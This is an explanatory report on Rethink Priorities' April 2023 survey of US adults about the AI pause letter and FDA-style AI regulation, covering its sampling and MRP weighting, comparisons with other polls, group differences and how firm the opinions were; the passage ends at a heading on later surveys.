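# Rethink Priorities' April 2023 US survey on the AI pause letter and AI regulation

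## The pause letter and how the survey was run

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the results of an online survey of 2,444 adults that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April 2023. Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one. They also estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, with 21% against. The survey included no other policy options. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, not a random sample, so Elsey and Moss adjusted the results statistically to make them representative.

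### The pause letter

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them.

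The signatories also asked developers to help policymakers set up new regulatory authorities for AI, track large pools of computing power, and establish liability for harm that AI causes. Both of the survey's policy questions therefore relate to proposals in the letter, although the comparison with the FDA is not in the letter.

The letter asked for a narrower pause than the phrase "a pause on AI" suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue, products already on the market could stay there, and the pause would apply to a very small pool of developers. It answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation.

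The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached the news a week later. On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed, having advised the Future of Life Institute's staff on the draft. Most other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. The letter also leaked before its planned release, and some people maliciously added false names, which the institute later had to remove. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The survey took place between those dates, a little over two weeks after the first press coverage, when many Americans would have known little or nothing about the proposal.

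### Rethink Priorities and the comparison with the FDA

Rethink Priorities, founded in 2018, calls itself a "think-and-do tank" and works on animal welfare, global health, catastrophic risks and AI. It funded the survey itself and was also involved in AI policy. In 2023, its AI Governance and Strategy Department launched a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to Impala's profile of the organisation, *Rethink Priorities*. However, Elsey and Moss published their methods in some detail, following the disclosure items proposed by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body.

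The regulation question relies on respondents' idea of what the FDA does. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it in the laboratory and on animals, and then in people. It sends the results to the agency, whose physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review them but do not normally test the drug themselves. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, they approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients, so they may accept dangers in a treatment for a fatal disease that they would refuse in one for a mild complaint. The agency generally expected two well-designed clinical trials. Its leaders have since relaxed that expectation, though BioPharma Dive reports that they may still sometimes ask for two.

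The FDA regulates riskier medical devices more strictly. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need approval before selling them. Makers of moderate-risk devices, such as dialysis equipment, usually need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages, are subject to what the FDA calls general controls, and most don't require advance notification.

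FDA-style regulation of AI could mean a strict licence or something much looser, and a respondent who answered yes may have had either in mind. Under a strict licence, a developer would have to prove its system safe before selling it. The pause letter's signatories wanted to intervene much earlier, by stopping training.

### Recruitment

Elsey and Moss recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform whose members take part in studies for pay. Respondents had chosen to join the platform, so this was an opt-in sample rather than one the pollster selected at random. On 14 April 2023 (according to the PDF's disclosure section; the forum version's methodology section gives 21 April), 2,523 US residents aged 18 or over entered the survey. Before entering, they saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", an estimated length of about five minutes and the payment of £0.75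 (roughly 93 US cents).

The description was deliberately bland, so people with strong feelings about AI had no special reason to click on it. This avoided one common source of bias, but it could not affect who had chosen to join Prolific.

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents without quotas and relied entirely on statistical adjustment afterwards to match the sample to the country's mix of ages, incomes and parties. The questionnaire, in English, combined questions adapted from earlier polls by YouGov, Monmouth University and Harris-MITRE with standard background questions. The background questions included two attention checks, one at the start and one towards the end, and respondents had to pass both. Excluding people who failed a check, withheld consent or did not finish left 2,444 respondents, about 97% of those who had started.

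### From the sample to the population

Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate the opinions of the US adult population from these 2,444 people's answers. MRP models how answers vary with people's characteristics, then weights the predictions by how common each combination of characteristics is in the population.

The regression comes first. For each survey question the authors fitted a model that predicts a person's answer from:

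- age bracket, sex and race;
- education and household income;
- party identification;
- state and region, with the Republican share of the state's vote in the 2020 presidential election.

They let the effect of education differ by age, and the effect of sex differ by race.

Rethink Priorities next built a table of the population. The Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey supplied the number of adults with each combination of characteristics, such as women of a given age, race, education and income in Ohio. The Census Bureau does not record party, so Rethink Priorities used a second survey, the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, to model how likely people of each type were to identify with each party. It then used those probabilities to split every row of the table by party.

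In the last step the model predicts an answer for every row, and the authors average the predictions, counting each row in proportion to its size:

national estimate = sum over all rows of (row's share of the population × predicted support in that row)

An example with a single characteristic shows what this does. All the figures in it are invented.

| | Support for a pause | Share of the sample | Share of the population |
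|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 46% | 80% | 45% |
| 45 and over | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Overall support | | 48.8% | 53.7% |

The raw sample gives 0.80 × 46 + 0.20 × 60 = 48.8%. Weighting the same answers to match the population's true age mix gives 0.45 × 46 + 0.55 × 60 = 53.7%. The minority becomes a majority because older people now count in proportion to their share of the population.

Ordinary weighting would do the same in so simple a case. The regression is more useful when there are many characteristics. Even with only four brackets each for age, race, education and income, two sexes and 51 states and districts make more than 26,000 combinations before party is included, so most combinations contain none of the 2,444 respondents. A multilevel model deals with this by also using the answers of similar people to estimate each group's views. Suppose a group has five respondents, four of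 whom support a pause (invented figures again). The raw figure of 80% is close to worthless. If the rest of the data lead the model to expect 52% in such a group, and this expectation carries as much weight as 20 further respondents, the estimate becomes (5 × 80 + 20 × 52) ÷ 25 = 57.6%. If the group had 500 respondents and the same 80%, the estimate would be 78.9%, because the group's own answers would far outweigh the expectation. In a real model, the weight of the expectation depends on how much groups differ from one another in the data. The drawback of this method is that a small group with truly unusual views will look more ordinary than it is.

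The model also gives a 95% interval for each estimate, a range with a 95% probability of containing the true population figure under the model's assumptions.

### How far the sample stands for the country

Elsey and Moss describe their responses as "poststratified to be representative of the US population", but calling the survey "nationally representative" would overstate this. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted AAPOR guidance that pollsters using volunteer panels should avoid claims of "representativeness" altogether, and that a margin of sampling error for such a sample is misleading. The survey's 95% intervals come from the model, so they are not sampling margins in that sense, but they are valid only if the model's assumptions about who is missing from the sample are correct.

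MRP corrects only for the characteristics in the model. In the invented example, suppose that older people on Prolific are more at ease with technology than other older people, and that support for a pause among all older Americans is really 70%, not 60%. The true national figure is then 59.2%, but the adjusted estimate stays at 53.7%. Reweighting by age cannot reveal the gap, and a larger sample would not help. Volunteer samples are often large, so their estimates look precise while remaining biased. The paper *nonprobsvy* (2025), which introduces software for analysing such surveys, describes this as the "big data paradox".

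Rethink Priorities checked for one possible source of bias, that people recruited online may use the internet more than the general public. It had asked respondents how often they used the internet but could not include this in the MRP model. It therefore built a separate set of conventional weights that included internet use and compared the two sets of results, which differed little if at all. Where infrequent users did answer differently, they tended to be more concerned about AI, which suggests that having too few of them in the sample is unlikely to have led the survey to overstate concern.

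The check can't account for people who never go online, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, because they can't answer an online survey. In 2021 they made up about 7% of US adults, too few to change the results much. Even if every one of them opposed a pause, support would fall only from 51% to about 47%, and opposition would rise from 25% to about 30%. It is harder to rule out that Prolific members differ from people who are online just as often but would never fill in questionnaires for small sums, because frequency of internet use would not reveal that difference.

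The usual size of such errors is partly known because researchers can check the answers to some survey questions. For *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), Pew Research Center put the same questions to three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels, nearly 30,000 people in all. It compared the weighted results with 28 benchmarks from government data on matters such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) uses Pew's average error for the "typical" opt-in survey in its simulations. The random panels were less accurate on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three overstated by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3.

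Much of the opt-in error came from "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested remedies on 11,114 people whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. One remedy was to ask trap questions, such as whether they had ever visited the International Space Station; 10% said they had. Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut the share answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions from 7% to 1%. It also exposed a second bias, towards Kamala Harris, among the sincere respondents. Donald Trump had won the election by about two points, but the sample had the candidates level before the screening and Harris three points ahead afterwards. The bogus respondents had masked this bias because they tended to claim a vote for the winner.

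It is uncertain how much of this applies to the 2023 survey. Mercer's respondents came from Lucid, a marketplace that pools many sources, while the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* lists Prolific among the platforms with better quality controls than the older Amazon Mechanical Turk. Pew's weights in that test also left out party, which Elsey and Moss included in their model, so a partisan lean of the kind Mercer found should have biased their estimates less. But their model would not have corrected for a lean in attitudes to technology.

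As a rough test, if the average error Pew found lowered support and raised opposition by its full amount on each question, support for a pause would be about 45% against 31% opposed, and support for FDA-style regulation about 64% against 27%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents on both questions, but those supporting a pause would no longer be a majority. Estimates for young adults need more caution because the opt-in samples in Pew Research Center's comparison were off by an average of 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29.

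## Support for a pause and for FDA-style regulation, overall and by group

### The pause question

Elsey and Moss told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on certain kinds of AI research. They also gave a short statement of the opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders". They estimated that 51% of US adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

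Rethink Priorities adapted its pause question from one that YouGov asked on 3 April, five days after the pause letter reached the news. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In that poll, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

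People in that poll read only the signatories' side of the argument. To find out whether this had influenced them, YouGov ran an experiment on 7–11 April, in which it assigned 1,000 adult citizens at random to one of three wordings:

- the bare question, with no mention of the letter or of anyone's arguments;
- the original wording;
- a balanced wording, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring large social and economic benefits.

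YouGov's article reports support of 57%, 61% and 60% respectively, and opposition of 22%, 19% and 20%. Elsey and Moss cite the same poll as 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition, with 60% support and 21% opposition for the balanced wording. The one-point differences are probably due to rounding.

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) provides a fourth set of results, from an online poll of 2,203 adults on 3–6 April. Respondents answered a question about "a pause on the development of advanced AI", which did not specify how long the pause would last. They had already read in an earlier question that Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other prominent people in technology wanted a pause.

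| Poll, April 2023 | Arguments respondents saw | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | For a pause | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| Morning Consult, 3–6 April | For a pause, in an earlier question | 56% | 21% | 23% | 73% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, bare question | None | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, original wording | For a pause | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
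| YouGov, 7–11 April, balanced wording | For and against | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | For and against | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure. Its figures are calculated from the published percentages, and none of the pollsters reported them.

### Why support was lower than in YouGov's polls

Elsey and Moss suggest that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may explain the lower support. They had changed the wording to reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give the answer a question seems to invite.

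YouGov's experiment was too small to rule this out. Support was only one point lower when the critics' argument was added (60% rather than 61%), and YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly five points, and the difference between two versions has a margin of about seven. The critics' argument could therefore have lowered support by as much as eight points, which is nearly the whole gap between YouGov's balanced wording and the 51% that Elsey and Moss found.

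The two balanced wordings also presented the disagreement differently. YouGov set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed critics, whereas Elsey and Moss set some technology leaders against others. A respondent who knew nothing about AI and deferred to the experts would have known which side to take in YouGov's version but not in Elsey and Moss's. YouGov's experiment did not test the effect of this difference, so Elsey and Moss's explanation is plausible but unproven.

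The answer options are another possible cause, because Elsey and Moss offered a neutral answer and YouGov did not. A neutral option can attract people who mildly favour a pause, but it can also attract people who mildly oppose one, and opposition in the Rethink Priorities survey was five points higher than under YouGov's balanced wording. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause (51 of 76), against 75% in YouGov's balanced version (60 of 80). Even if every neutral respondent had backed a pause when pressed, that share would have risen only to 74% (71 of 96). The neutral option may well have reduced support, but it can't account for the additional opposition.

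A nine-point difference between two organisations' polls is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because YouGov's own results differed by eight points when it asked the same question twice. Support fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% on 7–11 April, a larger drop than sampling error would usually produce, even with 333 people in the later group. The later poll covered only citizens, and its respondents had already answered questions about whether AI and eight other threats might end humanity, though those questions should, if anything, have made a pause more attractive.

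Some of the difference may come from who joins each panel. In Morning Consult's poll, people who used AI at least once a week supported a pause by 64% to 28%. Those who had not used it in the past month supported one by 52% to 18%, with 30% undecided. Regular users were more likely to take either side, but their opposition was higher relative to their support. YouGov also found frequent users more likely to oppose a pause and much less likely to be unsure. The MRP model did not include AI use, so if Prolific's members used AI more than other Americans of the same age, education and party, the survey would have overstated opposition somewhat.

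None of this contradicts the claim in Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) that support exceeded opposition across different framings and surveys. The smallest lead in the table, from Rethink Priorities' own survey, is 26 points.

### The regulation question

Elsey and Moss also asked whether AI "should be regulated by a federal agency", followed in brackets by a comparison with the FDA's approval of drugs and medical devices. In response, 70% said yes, 21% said no and 9% didn't know. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, gives the question's wording and notes that, unlike the pause question, it came with no arguments on either side.

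The 70% falls between two earlier results that Elsey and Moss cite. The higher one is from MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 adults online for MITRE in November 2022, and 82% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection". MITRE's press release and Elsey and Moss both describe this as support for government regulation, but the statement respondents saw did not mention the government or any agency. It also named a benefit that few people would reject. The 82% therefore measures support for a much broader idea than FDA-style regulation.

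Monmouth University's (2023) lower result is harder to reconcile with the Rethink Priorities survey. Monmouth asked 805 adults in late January whether they would "favor or oppose having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", again with the comparison to the FDA. It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Support was 15 points lower than in the Rethink Priorities survey less than three months later, and opposition was 20 points higher. Elsey and Moss call the two questions "very similar" and report both results, but do not explain the gap.

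Several possible explanations can be checked against the published figures, and some of them fail.

Monmouth's margin of sampling error was 5.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 61%. Subtracting the average opt-in error from the Rethink Priorities estimate still leaves 64%, and narrowing the gap even this far requires Monmouth's figure to be too low and Rethink Priorities' to be too high.

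Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when respondents volunteered it, and 4% did, compared with 9% in the online survey. Even if all 9% had said no, opposition would have been 30%, still 11 points below Monmouth's figure.

Differences in the samples' party makeup can't explain the gap between the two polls either. In Monmouth's poll, 70% of Democrats were in support, so only a sample made up entirely of Democrats would have matched the Rethink Priorities result.

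**Age.** Monmouth found 76% support among adults under 35 and just under half among older adults. Rethink Priorities' estimate for the whole country is close to Monmouth's figure for adults under 35. If older people on Prolific think more like younger adults than is usual for their age, the estimate will be too high, because MRP can't correct for that. Monmouth had less of this problem because it telephoned a random sample.

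Monmouth's interviewers offered both "favor" and "oppose", while Elsey and Moss asked a yes-or-no question about whether AI should be regulated. People tend to agree with a proposition when the alternative isn't stated. Because the question mentioned the FDA in brackets, some respondents may also have answered the simpler question of whether AI needs regulating at all, and MITRE's result suggests a large majority would say yes to that. However, Monmouth's earlier questions should have increased support for regulation, because its interviewers had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and had asked about armed drones and robotic nurses.

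Between January and mid-April, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared. AI Impacts lists three other polls from that spring with comparable questions, by the research companies Public First and Ipsos and the progressive think tank Data for Progress. In date order, the polls seem to show opinion changing quickly. The last column is again calculated from the published percentages.

| Poll, 2023 | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
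|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | Federal agency, compared with the FDA | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March | New agency similar to the FDA | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March (likely voters) | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Federal agency, compared with the FDA | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| Ipsos, late April | Oversight body dedicated to AI | 69% | 18% | 79% |

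The trend is not fully convincing, because Monmouth's was the only telephone poll of the five and the proposals differed. A later poll also does not fit the trend. In September, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University found that 62% of 1,006 adults supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 38% opposed it (VPA, 2023). The public had heard far more about AI by then than in January, yet the result was closer to Monmouth's than to Rethink Priorities'.

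The surveys' results probably differ because of a combination of the sample, the yes-or-no wording and perhaps some real change of opinion. In all of them, more Americans favoured a federal regulator than opposed one. The share opposed varied, and the 21% in the Rethink Priorities survey is at the low end.

### Differences by sex, age and party

In every group Elsey and Moss examined, more people supported a pause than opposed one, and they describe support for regulation as sizable across groups. Their text gives almost no subgroup percentages. Those figures and the 95% intervals around every estimate appear only in their charts, so for most of the differences below, this report gives the direction but not the exact size.

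Women were more favourable than men to both policies. Men opposed a pause about 1.5 times as often as women, the only difference for which Rethink Priorities gives a size. People in the oldest age bracket were the most supportive of a pause, and Rethink Priorities mentions no age difference on regulation. Views on a pause did not clearly differ by party, but Democrats were more favourable to regulation than Republicans or independents.

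Morning Consult's poll is a useful check on the pause findings because it took place within two weeks of the Rethink Priorities survey and its subgroup figures are available.

| Morning Consult, 3–6 April 2023 | Support a pause | Oppose | Don't know or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| Women | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Aged 18–34 | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Aged 65 and over | 67% | 12% | 22% |
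| Democrats | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Independents | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Republicans | 61% | 17% | 23% |

Elsey and Moss found older people more sceptical than younger people that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, so a stronger belief in powerful AI does not explain older people's support for a pause either. Among Morning Consult's respondents born in 1997 or later, 37% supported a pause and 38% opposed it. There were only 251 of them, too few to show which side was ahead. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that support for a pause exceeded opposition in every group of Americans, including groups narrower than the ones Elsey and Moss examined.

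The difference between men and women was less consistent across the two surveys. In Morning Consult's poll, women were less likely than men to support a pause, because 30% of them gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 73% of both men and women supported it. Among all respondents, men were about 1.2 times as likely as women to oppose a pause, compared with 1.5 times in Rethink Priorities' survey. Together, the surveys suggest that men were more often opposed, but whether women were more often in favour seems to depend on the answers a pollster offers to people who have no firm view.

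The two surveys had similar results by party. Republicans in Morning Consult's poll were three points more supportive of a pause than Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents had read Musk's name a few questions earlier, which may have raised support among Republicans. Monmouth University found a much larger party gap in support for a federal regulator, with 70% of Democrats in favour, 56% of independents and 36% of Republicans.

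Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why party mattered for regulation but not for a pause. People may have pictured a pause that the companies imposed on themselves, without government involvement. Some people may also have objected specifically to the FDA's way of regulating.

Other answers in Morning Consult's poll lend some support to the idea that government involvement divided the parties. Republicans were slightly more favourable than Democrats to a pause, but less favourable to an international agreement on the use of AI (56% of Republicans supported one, compared with 64% of Democrats). Governments would have to negotiate such an agreement, whereas companies could pause by themselves. However, Morning Consult had introduced both proposals as actions "to regulate" AI, so the word alone did not put Republicans off a pause.

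MITRE's poll fits the same explanation. It asked about the importance of five consumer protections, such as protection from unsafe systems and from abusive uses of data, and Democrats and Republicans never differed by more than four points. This is only modest evidence, because about nine in ten people in each party called every protection important, leaving little room for a difference. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded from that year's polls that support for regulation was similar in the two parties. That may be true of regulation in general, but Monmouth's poll and the Rethink Priorities survey both show a party difference when the regulator is a federal agency modelled on the FDA. Separating the authors' two reasons would take an experiment that varied the comparison with the FDA while keeping the federal agency in the question.

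## Worry, expected harm and how firm the opinions were

Many people who wanted AI regulated worried little about it. Elsey and Moss asked respondents how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. An estimated 70% wanted FDA-style regulation and 28% worried at least a fair amount, so at least 42% (70 − 28) wanted regulation but worried only a little or not at all. By the same subtraction, at least 23% supported a pause but worried only a little or not at all.

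Elsey and Moss asked about everyday worry because they found an earlier YouGov question hard to interpret. In that poll, 18% of people were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. "Concerned" could mean that they thought this was probable, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or felt anxious about it. The low level of everyday worry suggests that anxiety was the least common of these meanings. However, Elsey and Moss didn't ask about worry over other issues, so their results can't show whether this level of worry is low for a public issue.

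### Extinction and machine intelligence

Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". In YouGov's poll, which set no time limit, 44% of respondents called extinction very or somewhat likely, and some of them may have been thinking of the distant future. The answer labels also differed, so someone who chose "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll might have chosen "slightly likely" in Elsey and Moss's.

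Far more people expected AI to become powerful than expected it to be fatal. An estimated 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, including 40% who thought it at least highly likely. Another 15% thought it not at all likely.

People might understate their belief in extinction from AI for fear of seeming unhinged, or overstate it for fear of seeming naive. To check for this, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess what share of the US population thought such an extinction at least moderately likely, since people who hide their own view may still report honestly what they think others believe. Most (64%) guessed between 0% and 20%. Respondents chose from bands such as 0–10%, so Elsey and Moss fitted a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the answers to estimate exact percentages. The mean guess for the 10-year period was 18%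 and the median 13%, both higher than the 9% who expressed the belief themselves.

The gap could mean that some people were hiding their fears, that respondents overestimated how many others were afraid, or that they found an unfamiliar kind of question difficult. Elsey and Moss could not tell these explanations apart. Guesses about a small percentage also tend to be too high on average, because nobody can guess below zero. If the true share is 9%, a wild guess can be 60 points too high but at most 9 points too low. This would raise the mean more than the median, as seen in the results.

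In a separate question, respondents picked the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% picked AI. When Rethink Priorities posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader compared them with estimates from Metaculus, a forecasting website:

| Cause | Share of US adults picking it as the likeliest cause of extinction | Metaculus estimate that it would be the cause, if a global catastrophe occurred |
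|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 31% |
| Climate change | 27% | 7% |
| Asteroid impact | 9% | – |
| Pandemic | 8% | 14% natural, 28% engineered |
| AI | 4% | 46% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the left one counts people, the right one gives probabilities, and a global catastrophe need not cause extinction. In reply, Rethink Priorities accepted that the rankings might still show a real difference of opinion, since AI came last among the public and first among the forecasters. It added that allowing only one choice could hide AI's standing if many people would have put it second.

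In the extreme case where everyone who picked one of the other four causes would have put AI second, AI would still have only 4% of first choices, but more people would rank it above nuclear war (27 + 9 + 8 + 4 = 48%) than below it (42%). The survey didn't collect second choices, so AI's true position is unknown.

Party loyalty may have affected these answers too. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change, while Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war. An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI. Rethink Priorities wondered whether some people chose the threat a good member of their party ought to worry about, without thinking much about extinction.

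### Good, harm and the conflict with Monmouth

An estimated 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, 19% expected an even balance, and 2% had no opinion. Given how many adults supported FDA-style regulation, at least 18% must have wanted it while expecting more good than harm.

Monmouth University found far less optimism in January 2023. In its poll, 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 46% expected about equal amounts. Elsey and Moss call this difference the largest between their results and earlier polls.

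They point out that Monmouth offered only three answer options, while Rethink Priorities let people choose between degrees of good and harm. A person who expected slightly more good than harm might have chosen "about equal" in Monmouth's poll and a mildly positive answer in the later one. But this can't explain the whole gap. The share choosing the middle option was 27 points lower in Rethink Priorities' survey than in Monmouth's. Even if all 27 points had moved to the positive side, the share expecting more good than harm would have risen only from 9% to 36%, and the share expecting more harm would have stayed at 41%.

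The description of AI probably mattered too. Monmouth's interviewers mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves" just before asking what would happen if computer scientists "really were able to develop" computers with artificial intelligence. This made AI sound like a future invention, although 46% of the same respondents used voice recognition at least once a week. Elsey and Moss suggest that mentioning thinking computers made people imagine something hostile. Respondents in April may have been thinking of chatbots instead.

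Elsey and Moss also mention that Monmouth's poll was earlier and smaller, but neither difference explains much of the 39-point gap in optimism. The gap is far larger than Monmouth's margin of error. The polls were less than three months apart, and Monmouth's results on this question had moved by no more than three points since 2015. The opt-in sample may have leaned towards people who like technology, but errors of this size would be very unusual even for opt-in samples. Only an experiment that varies the description and the answer options separately could show how much each contributed. Until then, neither poll is good evidence that Americans in general were optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

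### Which attitudes went with support

Elsey and Moss used multiple regression to find which beliefs about AI were associated with support for each policy. This method estimates how an answer varies with one belief among people who are otherwise alike. Their models included the AI questions and background characteristics such as age, sex and party. They treated the answers about each belief as ordered. Steps from one answer to the next could differ in the size of their effect, but all had to move support in the same direction. To show the effect of worry, for example, they varied it from its lowest to its highest level, kept the other AI beliefs at the sample's median, and averaged the predictions over the demographic groups.

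Support for a pause was higher among people who expected more harm, worried more, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

Only the expected balance of good and harm was reliably linked to views on regulation, and people who expected more good were more likely to say no to it. Worry and belief in extinction tended to go with support, but Elsey and Moss did not consider these links robust. They give no reason for the difference from the pause results. One possible reason is that the beliefs overlap. Expected harm was strongly linked to worry, more so than belief in extinction or in superhuman AI was. Elsey and Moss suggest that expected harm may act as a "catch-all measure" of how good or bad people think AI is. If so, worry would add little to the model once expected harm was included. Regulation's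 wide appeal may also have weakened the links, since many people who weren't worried supported it.

These associations come from a single point in time, so they do not show that making people more worried would make them support a pause. Some people may have disliked AI first and then predicted harm from it.

The results by age and sex seem to contradict the regression. The share of respondents who thought extinction was at all likely fell with age, yet the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more supportive of a pause.

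There is no real contradiction, because a pattern between groups can run opposite to the pattern among the people within them. In this invented example, people who expect extinction are more likely to support a pause at every age:

| Invented figures | Share expecting extinction | Support among those who expect it | Support among the rest | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 10% | 80% | 58% | 60.2% |
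| Younger people | 30% | 65% | 40% | 47.5% |

Older people are still more supportive overall, because something other than extinction makes them favour a pause. In the real survey's regression, which compares people of similar age and the same sex, those who thought extinction less likely were less likely to want a pause, so the survey doesn't show that doubting extinction increases support. The group results do imply that older people's greater support didn't come from thinking extinction more likely, because they thought it less likely.

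A likely reason for the women's result is that they expected more harm from AI than men did in the same survey. The evidence on older people comes from other polls. Monmouth found that 61% of people aged 55 and over were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, compared with 46% of those under 35. Older people may therefore have found the threat more worrying even if they thought it less likely. Rethink Priorities (2025) found that older adults and women agreed more with statements about the risks of AI and were less favourable to speeding up its development. A general wariness of AI could explain all these results, but none of the surveys tested this.

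### Did respondents have opinions to report?

Elsey and Moss acknowledged that some answers might be pseudo-opinions, which people form on the spot because someone has asked, rather than views they held before the survey. They cited a 1980 experiment in which the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act of 1975". There was no such law, but 33% took a side. When the researchers offered "no opinion" as an answer, up to 10% still took a side, according to Psych Web's *Other Problems with Polls*.

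Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed this experiment and similar ones and concluded that many respondents guess what an unfamiliar proposal means, then apply their general outlook, so such answers are not necessarily random. In one study, 26–31% of a national sample gave opinions on two real but very obscure pieces of legislation. Some people supported the Monetary Control Act because they assumed it would fight inflation, when it dealt with bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found the same habit in Britain, where people more interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented bill.

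The pause letter was real, and the survey question explained it, so respondents had more information than Bishop's respondents did. But many of them probably knew little about AI. In January, 35% of Monmouth's respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 52% a little and 13% nothing. Yet in the April estimates, only 4% of adults answered "don't know" on a pause, and 9% on regulation. Given how little many people had heard about AI, these low figures suggest that a good number of them made up their minds while reading the question. The low level of daily worry also suggests this, since opinions tend to be more stable on issues that matter to people.

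Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary, compared their questions with differently worded ones from other polls, and planned qualitative research into how people understood the subject. The comparison shows that the lead for each policy did not depend on one pollster's wording, but not that respondents already held these opinions before they were asked. People with the same general wariness could improvise the same answer to every version of a question. The regression results make it unlikely that most respondents were answering at random, but answers improvised from a general outlook would also be consistent with one another.

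To find out whether people's opinions last, researchers have to ask the same people again. The political scientist Philip Converse did this with questions about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between people's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect consistency. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion, while critics blamed imprecise questions. Rethink Priorities surveyed people only once, so its results can't show how many would have given the same answers a month later, or after hearing a longer debate. The 51% and 70% are best read as the public's first reactions to a short description of each policy.

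## What later surveys found, June 2023 to late 2026

### Rethink Priorities' follow-ups in 2023

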